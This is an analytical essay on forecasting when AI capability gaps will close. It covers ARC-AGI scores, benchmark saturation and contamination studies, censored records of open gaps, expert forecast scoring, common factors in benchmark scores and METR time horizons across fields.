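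ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares Astra's move counts with a baseline from about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to keep using fewer moves than AI systems even after those systems learned to finish the games.

| Version | Early score | Later score | Time between them |
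|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | 20%, 2020 contest | 87.5%, o3 preview, December 2024 | More than four years |
| 2 (March 2025) | 3.0%, May 2025 | 95.0%, Astra, September 2026 | 16 months |
| 3 (March 2026) | 0.50%, best model at launch | 62.7%, Astra, September 2026, standard harness | Less than six months |

### What the series supports

People who expect the remaining gaps to close soon can cite the last column of the table. Their strongest evidence is Version 3, which tests exploration and planning, unlike the earlier versions. Practice on static puzzles should therefore have helped less, but Astra still closed most of the gap in less than six months.

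Sceptics can argue that if a high score on version 1 had meant that AI systems could now reason about unfamiliar patterns in general, early scores would not have been as low as 3% on version 2 and below 1% on version 3. On this view, each closure mostly reflected progress on the specific test that developers were working on.

Both sides cite facts that they should have expected whichever reading was right. The designers built each version around things that current systems couldn't do, so scores would start near zero however broad the earlier gains were. Each version also had an audience and prize money ($2 million in 2026), so a quick closure is weak evidence about a similar gap that has neither. A version that the designers had finished and kept private before the previous one closed would help to separate the two readings. If Astra did well on it at the first attempt, its gains would be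 hard to attribute to work on the benchmark.

One comparison outside the series slightly favours the sceptics. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gave Astra 61 on its broad index of capability, the same score as its predecessor, according to The Next Web. Astra had improved at long pieces of office work and made up fewer facts, but it had got worse at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long texts. If a general advance had produced the leap on ARC-AGI-3, the index would probably have risen too. However, the comparison relies on a version of the index that Artificial Analysis wanted to improve, and replaced with a harder one the next day.

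ARC Prize gives another reason for caution about other abilities, which is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while most work outside a test has neither. It regards Astra as a large step forward, but doesn't claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

### Fresh and altered questions

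Another way to look for the effect of attention is to give a model new questions of a familiar kind. If it does much worse on them, exposure to the old questions may have inflated its earlier score. This only works if the new questions are as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to arrange.

The size of a large commercial model's drop in score between the first two versions of ARC-AGI doesn't measure how much the model had memorised. CompressARC, a system that starts from scratch on every puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone, solved at least 20% of version 1 but only 4% of version 2. Exposure to other puzzles can't explain that fall, so version 2 must be much harder. The Tiny Recursive Model's score fell by about the same proportion, from 45% to 8%.

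The same doubt applies to the fall in ExploitBench scores between older and recent software flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the recent flaws has also become less certain. OpenAI first reported 5.5%, then changed this after publication to 11.5%, which Sol scored using a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell. The Next Web reports that the company is looking into changing it back. With either score, Sol did far worse on the recent flaws than on the older ones.

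Contests are a better source of fresh problems, because examiners write new ones each year and try to keep the standard steady. The 2025 olympiad problems were new when the Google and OpenAI systems reached gold-medal scores on them, so memorised answers can't explain those scores. The same applies to the perfect AI performance that Chollet and colleagues cite from the 2025 ICPC, an international programming contest for university students.

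But a good result on fresh problems doesn't rule out a large effect of attention. Suppose a company spends a year training a model on olympiad problems and the model becomes truly better at them. It will do just as well on next year's problems, so a fresh test will show no inflation. The company's attention still caused the improvement, and an ability nobody had targeted would not have improved in the same way. Even a perfectly matched fresh test would therefore reveal only part of the treatment effect of measurement, because it can expose contamination but not the benefit of purpose-built training.

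### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair jobs from open-source software projects. A program checks each repair by running tests on the repaired code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

The audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate their scores. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which would lower the scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites the audit as an example of a plateau caused by the test rather than the models' limits.

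These two errors matter most near the top of the scale. The audit found faulty tests in at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%. A model that already solves all the other problems can improve its score only by passing those tests. Writing good code may not be enough to pass them, but remembering the original repair would help a great deal. A rise from 30% to 70% on this benchmark is therefore better evidence of progress in programming than a rise from 80% to 90%.

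Given the audit, a forecaster who sees a late plateau followed by a sudden rise needs to check it before recording the gap as closed. The models may have improved, but they may also have learned to give answers that a faulty test marks as correct.

### A comparison of 60 benchmarks

If attention closes gaps, famous benchmarks should saturate sooner than less famous ones of the same age. Akhtar and colleagues tested this on 60 text-based benchmarks. For each one, they checked whether the differences between the five best models' scores were larger than the noise in the test.

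Write s₁ for the best score, s₅ for the fifth-best and n for the number of questions. The estimated noise in the difference between the two scores is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n].

The saturation index is then

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE.

An index near 1 means the five models are too close to tell apart, and an index near 0 means the benchmark still separates them. On MATH-500, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The noise is 0.034, so R is about 0.30 and S is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top five were 11.4 points apart, and S was 0.22. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

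Benchmarks with more citations tended to be more saturated, but they were also older and so had more time to collect citations. After Akhtar and colleagues controlled for age, the correlation was ρ = 0.22 (p = 0.12). If citations had no connection with saturation, chance would still produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in eight. The correlation between saturation and the number of developers' reports that mentioned a benchmark was only 0.05 (p = 0.73). Benchmarks with private test questions were no less saturated than public ones.

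These results count against the simplest version of the attention argument, which is that the more a benchmark is discussed, the faster models improve on it. The figure for developers' reports is the strongest evidence, because those reports come closest to showing what the companies cared about. But the study doesn't rule out a large effect of attention, for several reasons.

One limitation is the small number of benchmarks. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.22 in a sample of this size is compatible with a true value from slightly below zero to about 0.45. The comparison of private and public tests is weaker still, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, a result this favourable would have occurred by chance about 6% of the time, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit from keeping benchmarks private.

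The choice of benchmarks matters more. Akhtar and colleagues drew most of their candidates from 61 documents by major developers and kept those that appeared in at least five. They added some widely cited benchmarks and others to fill gaps in the range of languages and formats. All 60 had therefore already received a good deal of attention, so the study compares benchmarks that received more attention with benchmarks that received somewhat less. Extra attention may not speed up progress on a benchmark that already gets plenty, even if the initial attention made a large difference.

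Controlling for age may also remove part of the effect under study. Developers have had five years to work on a five-year-old benchmark, and Akhtar and colleagues suggest that this cumulative exposure drives saturation. But those five years also brought several generations of better models, so a forecaster can't tell from a link between age and saturation whether attention or general progress was responsible. The link is also modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old.

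Finally, the index measures how close the best models' scores are to each other, not how high they are. Five models that scored between 10% and 11% on a test of 500 questions would produce an index of 0.99, although the capability gap would still be large. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions to prevent contamination, also has an index of 0.99, with its top models at about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call such a case stagnation and warn against treating it as a solved task, but LiveBench still counts among the 29.

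The count of 29 also depends on a choice in the formula. The usual formula for sampling noise divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. Dividing by n would lower the index for MATH-500 from 0.92 to 0.14, and the benchmark would no longer count as saturated. When they tried this on the whole set, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five bands. But the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, so the correlations with citations and reports are more trustworthy than the count.

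A cleaner study would have to start before anyone published the tests. Researchers could write pairs of tests for comparable abilities, toss a coin to decide which of each pair to publish, and run new models on both for several years. If scores rose faster on the published tests, the difference would directly estimate the effect of attention. Researchers would need to guard the unpublished tests against leaks, because the questions pass through a company's servers whenever they run its model. ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles carry this risk, so it keeps a separate set that it never sends to commercial models.

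## Counting the gaps that stayed open or dropped from view

To learn how long a capability gap lasts, researchers have to keep testing for it until it closes, and often they don't. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks for language processing and computer vision. Only 1,935, or 51%, had results from three or more dates. For most of the others, nobody could tell from the record whether AI systems had mastered the task, had kept failing at it or had not been tested on it again.

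A forecaster who averages how long gaps took to close can only use tests that somebody kept running. If researchers tend to drop tests on which nothing works, the average will be too short. But some failures get more publicity than successes, so a list of what AI still can't do is also biased.

### How failures go missing

Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, then the largest collection of benchmark results, and stopped in mid-2022, before ChatGPT. Their percentages are therefore history and not a guide to current rates. For 654 of the benchmarks, they had at least five record-setting results spread over at least a year. Some benchmarks use several measures, so this gave 1,079 curves of the best score over time, which they sorted by shape:

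- 460 curves (43%) rose fairly steadily.
- 378 curves (35%) rose quickly and then barely moved.
- 241 curves (22%) stayed almost flat for a long time and then jumped.

The 35% are not necessarily closed gaps. A curve can go flat because systems have reached the test's ceiling, because the technology is stuck, or because researchers have lost interest. Only the first means that the gap has closed, and even then only as measured by test score. The curve's shape can't distinguish these cases, since progress that stopped at 40% can produce the same flat line as progress that stopped at 98%.

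Performance on some tasks stayed flat and then jumped late. A sceptic who counted failures during the flat stretch would have recorded those tasks as stuck, so a plateau of a few years is weak evidence of a lasting limit.

Ott and colleagues call a benchmark "disbanded" once no further results appear. The number of disbanded benchmarks was highest in 2021, but the data ended so soon afterwards that some of them may have had new results later. From a random sample of papers, Ott and colleagues also estimated that the data included only about a third of all record-setting results, so scores on some benchmarks that look abandoned may have kept improving without appearing in the data.

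They found that many language benchmarks stopped producing new records from 2019, and that these were not concentrated in particular types of task. This is mildly reassuring, because some concentration would be likely if researchers had been giving up on whole types of difficult work. But researchers may still have dropped the most hopeless tests of each type.

A newer count on this scale would be useful. The study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues can't serve as one, because its index measures whether anyone can tell the top models apart, not whether a gap closed.

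Follow-up also depends on popularity. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones and found that 35% of the popular ones had their own public leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. So we mostly know what happened to gaps measured by datasets whose creators set up a public leaderboard.

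Weak results can disappear even from a busy leaderboard. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that undisclosed private testing has distorted leaderboard rankings in favour of a few companies. If a company tests several versions of a model in private and submits only the best, the public record will leave out the failures.

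Other failures were never tested for. In a separate study, Ott's group compared existing medical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians wanted AI to do. They found no benchmarks for the most urgently wanted help, such as documentation and administration, so an AI system could have done this work badly without adding a failure to the record.

The same can happen to research. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a new method has to compete on tests and software that suit the established one, whose users have spent years tuning it. Their example is neural machine translation. Researchers had early versions in 1997, but statistical methods dominated until computing power, data and training techniques had improved enough for neural systems to beat them on the usual benchmarks. If closing a current gap requires such a method, the gap could stay open because nobody can keep working for ten years on a method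 that scores worse than the established one.

Critics of this argument object that nobody can test it, because every neglected idea Lotfi and colleagues mention eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't point to the ideas that died. They compare funding research to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which ones will turn out to matter. That is a sensible reason to fund unusual research, but a forecaster can't use it to estimate how many gaps remain open because such research wasn't funded. It is a better reason to widen a forecast's error bars than to move its date later.

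### Failures that get plenty of publicity

Many AI failures are remembered because a chatbot's silly mistake is easy to photograph and fun to share, and sceptics collect such mistakes. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, published essays in 2023 and 2024 that listed things AI would have to do before he would credit it with general intelligence. People repeat lists like these for years. When AI masters an item, the success may not be publicised as widely, particularly if the task is dull, such as summarising a film without inventing scenes.

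An old list can also make closed gaps look open. The research group AI Impacts regularly surveys AI researchers about when AI will be able to do certain tasks. In 2023 it asked again about all 32 tasks from its 2016 survey, including any that AI could already do (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). This was good practice because it preserved the comparison between years, but a reader who took the list for an inventory of current weaknesses would overcount them.

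Which bias is stronger probably depends on what the forecaster reads. Company announcements mention many closed gaps and few open ones, while a critic's essays do the opposite. Averaging the two impressions doesn't help, because they bear on different questions and each needs its own correction.

### Gaps that were still open when last seen

Suppose a forecaster has followed ten gaps. Four closed, after 1, 1, 2 and 3 years. The other six were still open at their last test, after 2, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5 years. Statisticians call these six observations censored, because the forecaster knows the minimum time each gap lasted but not when it will close.

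The four closed gaps lasted 1.75 years on average. That average excludes most of the cases, and the excluded gaps are the ones that lasted longest. Counting the open gaps as if they had closed on the day of their last test raises the average to 3.3 years, which is still too low because those gaps hadn't closed by then.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use for patients' survival times, avoids both mistakes. For each year in which a gap closed, it calculates the share of gaps still under observation that stayed open, then multiplies these shares together.

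| Year | Gaps under observation | Gaps that closed | Share that stayed open | Estimated share of all gaps still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 58% |

The number under observation falls by two between the second and third years because one gap closed and another dropped from view. In symbols, if n gaps are under observation just before a closing time and d of them close, then

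S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all closing times up to t,

where S(t) is the estimated share still open at time t. Here S(3) = 0.8 × 7/8 × 5/6, or about 58%. A forecaster who had looked only at the closed gaps would have expected them all to be gone by then. The record can't even supply a median closing time, because the estimate never falls to 50%.

With only ten cases, the usual margin-of-error formula gives a range from about 27% to 90%, so the estimate is useful mainly for correcting unjustified confidence that gaps close quickly.

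The method also assumes that gaps people stop tracking are as likely to close as those they keep tracking. The assumption matters little in this example. If the gap that dropped out after two years stayed open through the third, six of the ten were still open (60%), and if it closed, five were (50%). In general, the difference between the highest and lowest possible estimates equals the share of gaps that dropped out early. When half the benchmarks have hardly any follow-up, as in Ott and colleagues' data, that difference can be about 50 percentage points, and the only way to narrow it is to run current models on the abandoned tests.

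### Why a list of open gaps overstates persistence

Someone who distrusts the record of closed gaps and studies the remaining ones instead risks the reverse error, because gaps that last longer are more likely to appear on a list of open gaps.

Suppose 20 gaps appear every year, of which 10 will last one year and 10 will last nine. At any moment, the open gaps are the 10 short-lived ones that appeared in the past year and the 90 long-lived ones that appeared in the past nine. So 90% of open gaps are long-lived, although only half of new gaps are. Open gaps will last 8.2 years on average from start to finish (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9), compared with 5 years for all new gaps.

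Nearly all the weaknesses on this list are persistent, but half of new weaknesses disappear within a year. So we can't conclude from the list that a weakness discovered next month will probably persist.

The critic would still have a point about the gaps that exist today. Only 20 of the 100 will close in the coming year: all ten short-lived ones and the ten oldest long-lived ones. Unmeasured gaps that are open today have gone through the same selection, so they too should include a larger share of long-lived gaps than new gaps do. But many of them are already old. The gaps on the list last 8.2 years on average, and on average they have 4.1 years left. Anyone who expects current weaknesses to last their full duration again will overestimate the wait by a factor of two.

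These figures hold only if gaps appear at a steady rate and AI improves at a steady pace. If progress is speeding up, the long-lived gaps will close sooner than their past suggests.

### Lists fixed in advance

Both errors shrink if someone lists the tasks before the results are in and then reports on every one. This keeps both the failures and the tasks that AI masters quickly in the count. The results still depend on who chose the tasks and whether anyone checks them.

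In one of the older examples, AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016 about when each of 32 tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The tasks range from Atari games and hit songs to folding laundry, so they are not limited to what a computer can grade. Six and a half years later, Levermore (2023) judged in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* that AI had done 10 of the tasks and not the other 22, with a plausible range of 7 to 15 done. The researchers' forecasts implied about 9.

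Levermore graded the forecasts with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19, which Levermore later corrected to 0.21 after changing his mind about two tasks. In the original calculation, moving every forecast date 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer would have worsened the score to about 0.26 or 0.27. So the researchers had the overall pace roughly right, though progress was faster than they expected in text and code and slower in games and robotics.

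This is decent evidence against a general rule that experts expect too little, but it is old. Levermore's verdicts date from February 2023 and count only what labs had publicly shown, so they probably miss some tasks that a lab could have done. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts' respondents still gave AI only an even chance of proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22 years. Less than three years later, Astra had settled a central open question in group theory. The forecast looks nearly two decades too late, though a strict judge might want the system to choose its own theorems. The same respondents expected to wait 17 years for a machine that could wire a new house, and we can infer little about that from a proof in group theory.

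New rounds of the survey don't help much with scoring, and they take a long time to appear. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the organisers recruit respondents.

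#### Panels that forecast test scores

Other lists consist mainly of benchmark scores, which makes them easier to judge but gives them all the entry biases of benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 panel that forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

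The error of about five years is based on a score from very few problems. A reader's comment under the post points out that the hard set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem counts for nearly seven percentage points, and a standard 95% interval around five out of 15 runs from about 15% to 58%. The earlier leading models had solved one problem each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. The number of problems that at least one AI system could solve had therefore risen from three to five, a much smaller jump than from one to five. The test's operators also change the problems over time, so later scores could be lower, although the institute's question will still resolve at 33% or more.

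The institute picked this test because programming skill may help AI speed up AI research. That is a good reason to watch it, but the result is a poor guide to gaps in general because developers have been training models heavily on code.

Forecasters in an earlier tournament erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 resolved questions and found that participants had underestimated progress on the language-model tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. In a survey about 2025, by contrast, forecasters were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their largest miss described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they were about 20 points too low, partly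 because they had expected companies to be more reluctant to report results. Forecasters of published scores have to predict what companies will disclose as well as what their models can do.

In these lists, forecasters underestimated AI on several popular tests but were reasonably accurate on a broader set of tasks. That would fit the view that gaps close faster when they get attention, but the 2025 survey doesn't follow the pattern, and different people made the forecasts in different years.

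#### A bet on a critic's list

In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on how many of ten tasks AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight. The loser donates to a charity the winner chooses, with Marcus giving $2,000 if he loses and Brundage $20,000. An ordinary adult can do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Two require professional skill, and four are at the limit of human ability, including a Nobel-calibre discovery.

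The tasks come from Marcus's own lists, so they lean towards what a critic expected to be difficult for AI. The two men then left out all physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which probably made the list easier for AI.

Their rule about neglected tasks is unusually good. It lets the judges count a task as done if it is technically feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if no company has tried it. This partly removes the effect of attention, but it requires the judges to guess about experiments that nobody has run.

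The bet is still running. In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. In early 2025, forecasters on the public site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They also gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about novels before 2030, and 90% that it would convert arbitrary proofs into checkable form. So they expected AI to do many of the tasks eventually and Marcus to win anyway, presumably because of the deadline and the few hardest tasks. If AI does seven of the ten, Marcus will win even though seven gaps from a critic's list will have closed in three years, so the result is more useful as evidence if each task is recorded separately.

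#### Who checks the list

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten tasks that the blog's author chose in January. The author had given AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, so the expected total was about five. By 13 August, AI had clearly done two. It had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would, and several systems had solved every problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, including the hardest. The author thought AI had probably done the task involving a simple story game too, and called two more tasks unclear. The other five were still open, with four and a half months left in the year.

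One of the unclear tasks was organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Of the two AI models that helped the author with scoring, Claude Fable thought that AI had probably done this without anyone documenting it, while GPT-5.6 Sol thought that it probably hadn't. The author leaned towards Sol's view. Nobody seems to have set up a proper attempt. Fixing a list in advance prevents items from being dropped, but someone still has to test them.

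The author estimates that AI is becoming able to do the tasks 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Mathematics is well ahead of schedule, while logistics and video are roughly on schedule. The author admits in a footnote that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many people, is meant to reduce the influence of any one person's choices. A collection like this helps to count failures only if developers report each test separately, because the average can rise while scores on dozens of tests stay the same. Ott and colleagues also recommend against combining results into one number, but because they worry that developers would then work to raise that number.

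Another approach is to take tasks from work that someone already has to do. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a staff member lists tasks from their job, tries current AI on them and forecasts when it will succeed at the first attempt. When asked to rebuild the web interface of a complicated economic model, Claude Code produced a working interface, but it had too many factual errors and missing parts to be usable. The writer gave AI a 10% chance of managing this by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027. One researcher's job, all of it done at a computer, is a tiny sample. But the tasks are on the list because the work required them, and the standard is whether the writer would use the result. A larger version could draw tasks at random from many people's working weeks, including tasks that AI already does well.

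## Testing whether progress reaches tasks nobody had targeted

Testing AI on a random sample of people's work would be a good way to find out how often it succeeds at tasks nobody trained it for. Researchers have tried several other approaches, and each answers part of the question.

Benchmark scores may rise together because of one general ability, or because companies work on each field separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the first possibility the "deep" world and the second the "contingent" world. In the deep world, success at olympiad problems is some evidence of whether AI could guide a factory repair, while in the contingent world it mostly reflects where companies have spent their money.

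Progress in AI has sometimes stayed within the targeted task and sometimes spread to others. AlphaGo played go better than any human but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of web text were beating specialised systems at many language tasks.

### One factor behind many scores

Epoch AI used principal component analysis to see how many separate abilities benchmark scores reflect. The first component is the weighted total of benchmark scores that varies most between models. The second is another weighted total, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If the models that are good at one thing are good at everything, the first component will capture most of the variation.

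In the simplest case, K benchmarks each count equally and every pair has the same correlation r. Then

share of variation in the first component = [1 + (K − 1)r] ÷ K.

With five benchmarks, the first component accounts for 20% of the variance if the scores are unrelated (r = 0) and 77% if r = 0.71. A large first component therefore shows that the scores rise and fall together, but not why.

In Epoch AI's data, the first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it looks like a general capability. The second component was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating software but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as "Claude", and the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's.

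Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. But the analysis dates from around the release of Gemini 3, and the weakness didn't last. Claude Fable 5 scored highly on FrontierMath Tier 4 in June 2026, which could be because Anthropic had started working on mathematics or because the general ability had caught up.

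Other analyses find an even larger common factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70%, and finds up to two more factors larger than chance would produce. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the method and the choice of benchmarks.

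#### The effect of time

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone makes scores on different tasks correlate. Suppose a company has two independent teams, one working on spelling and the other on chess. If successive models score 20, 50 and 80 on both, the correlation is perfect even though the two abilities are unrelated.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. Across 19 models with scores on all five of a set of popular benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variation. He then subtracted from each score the value a straight-line trend predicted for the model's release date. The share fell to 77%, so models that were good for their time on one benchmark still tended to be good for their time on the others.

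This is evidence that the common factor reflects more than dates. It doesn't rule out the contingent world, though, because a company with more money than its rivals can buy better training data for every subject. Its models would then be ahead of the trend on all five benchmarks even if work on one subject didn't help with any other.

Krakauer also thinks the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change.

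His evidence for specialisation beneath the general factor is weaker than it looks. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing the component would produce almost the same average without any specialisation. If five benchmarks count equally, what is left of each model's scores has to add up to zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must then be below it on others, which forces the average correlation to −0.25.

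#### Why the factor may stop at the benchmarks

A common factor describes only the tests that went into the analysis. If a school tests its pupils in algebra, geometry, physics and chemistry, one factor will probably explain most of the differences in their scores, but the school still won't know which pupils could calm down a fight in the playground.

Epoch AI sorted a set of benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and compared how they rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. We would expect a wider difference if progress came mostly from separate work in each field, so this slightly favours the deep world. However, many of the pairs had few models in common, and covering many years of releases is enough by itself to raise the correlation between benchmarks.

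All these benchmarks also have a practical scoring method, which many unmeasured abilities lack. Part of the general factor could be an ability to do scoreable tasks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar point about Epoch AI's capabilities index, saying that the index measures a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks, which is related to capability but not identical to it.

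The choice of tests affects how many factors researchers find. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study of language models found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found only one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to collections of tests that cover too few abilities.

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. The tests involve solving abstract puzzles, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 ordinary benchmarks, as the deep view would predict. But their scores on the picture version of the abstract puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with those averages.

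The second number would be a striking exception if it were reliable. But with only ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The test looks unrelated to the general factor, and confirming that would require repeating it on many more models.

### How fast other fields improve

Correlations don't show whether AI is improving equally fast at different kinds of work. To compare rates of improvement, METR uses a system's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons on software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

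In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the idea to nine existing benchmarks. METR chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading systems and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. It assumed that

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.6, a model has a 50% chance at a one-hour task, about 35% at a two-hour task and about 65% at a half-hour task.

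When a benchmark published results for easy and hard tasks separately, METR could estimate both h and β. When it published only an overall score, METR assumed β was 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon h that would produce that score.

| Kind of task | Time horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
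| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving, using Tesla's system | Estimated by another method | About 20 months |

For a forecaster, the last column matters much more than the middle one. A horizon 64 times shorter than another is six doublings behind, so if it doubles every four months, it reaches the other's present level in two years. METR likewise estimated that computer use was about two years behind. But a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows only eightfold in five years, while one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold.

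People who expect the remaining gaps to close soon can point out that METR found exponential or faster growth in every field it could analyse. Computer use was a weak spot, but it was improving as fast as mathematics. If most unmeasured abilities are like that, they will reach the same level later.

Driving is the main exception. It is also the only one of these fields where the data came from actual use rather than a benchmark, and sceptics can fairly call that a bad sign. But it is a single case with poor data. Tesla owners reported through surveys and apps how far they drove before having to take over, and METR converted those distances into time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on motorways. Owners may use the system mainly where they expect it to work. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so Tesla's progress may not represent the best AI driving.

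#### What the comparison leaves out

METR warned that most of the fields it studied were ones AI is relatively good at. The benchmarks hardly test the skills required for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Because it had so few fields with short horizons, METR couldn't tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate. It also expected real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks, but didn't know whether they were harder by a constant factor or whether AI was improving at them more slowly. A constant factor would mean a delay of a few years, while slower improvement could mean a delay of decades.

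Some of the human times behind the estimates are rough. For the MATH benchmark, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. For the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, he relied on how long similar problems had taken him when preparing for job interviews. Errors in these times can change both the horizon and its apparent growth.

The method also fails for tasks whose length has little effect on their difficulty. On questions about videos, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR left such benchmarks out of its main comparison because a time horizon would mean little for them, so its finding of exponential growth across fields applies only where longer tasks are clearly harder.

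Even within software, each doubling of a system's time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR had assumed that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between about two minutes and 30 minutes. A system whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

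If computer use has a similar flat stretch, a jump in its horizon through that range would make the gap seem to close suddenly, even though models had gained little new ability. Nobody knows whether computer use has one, because the reanalysis covers only METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth of the horizon on those tasks.

### Messier tasks

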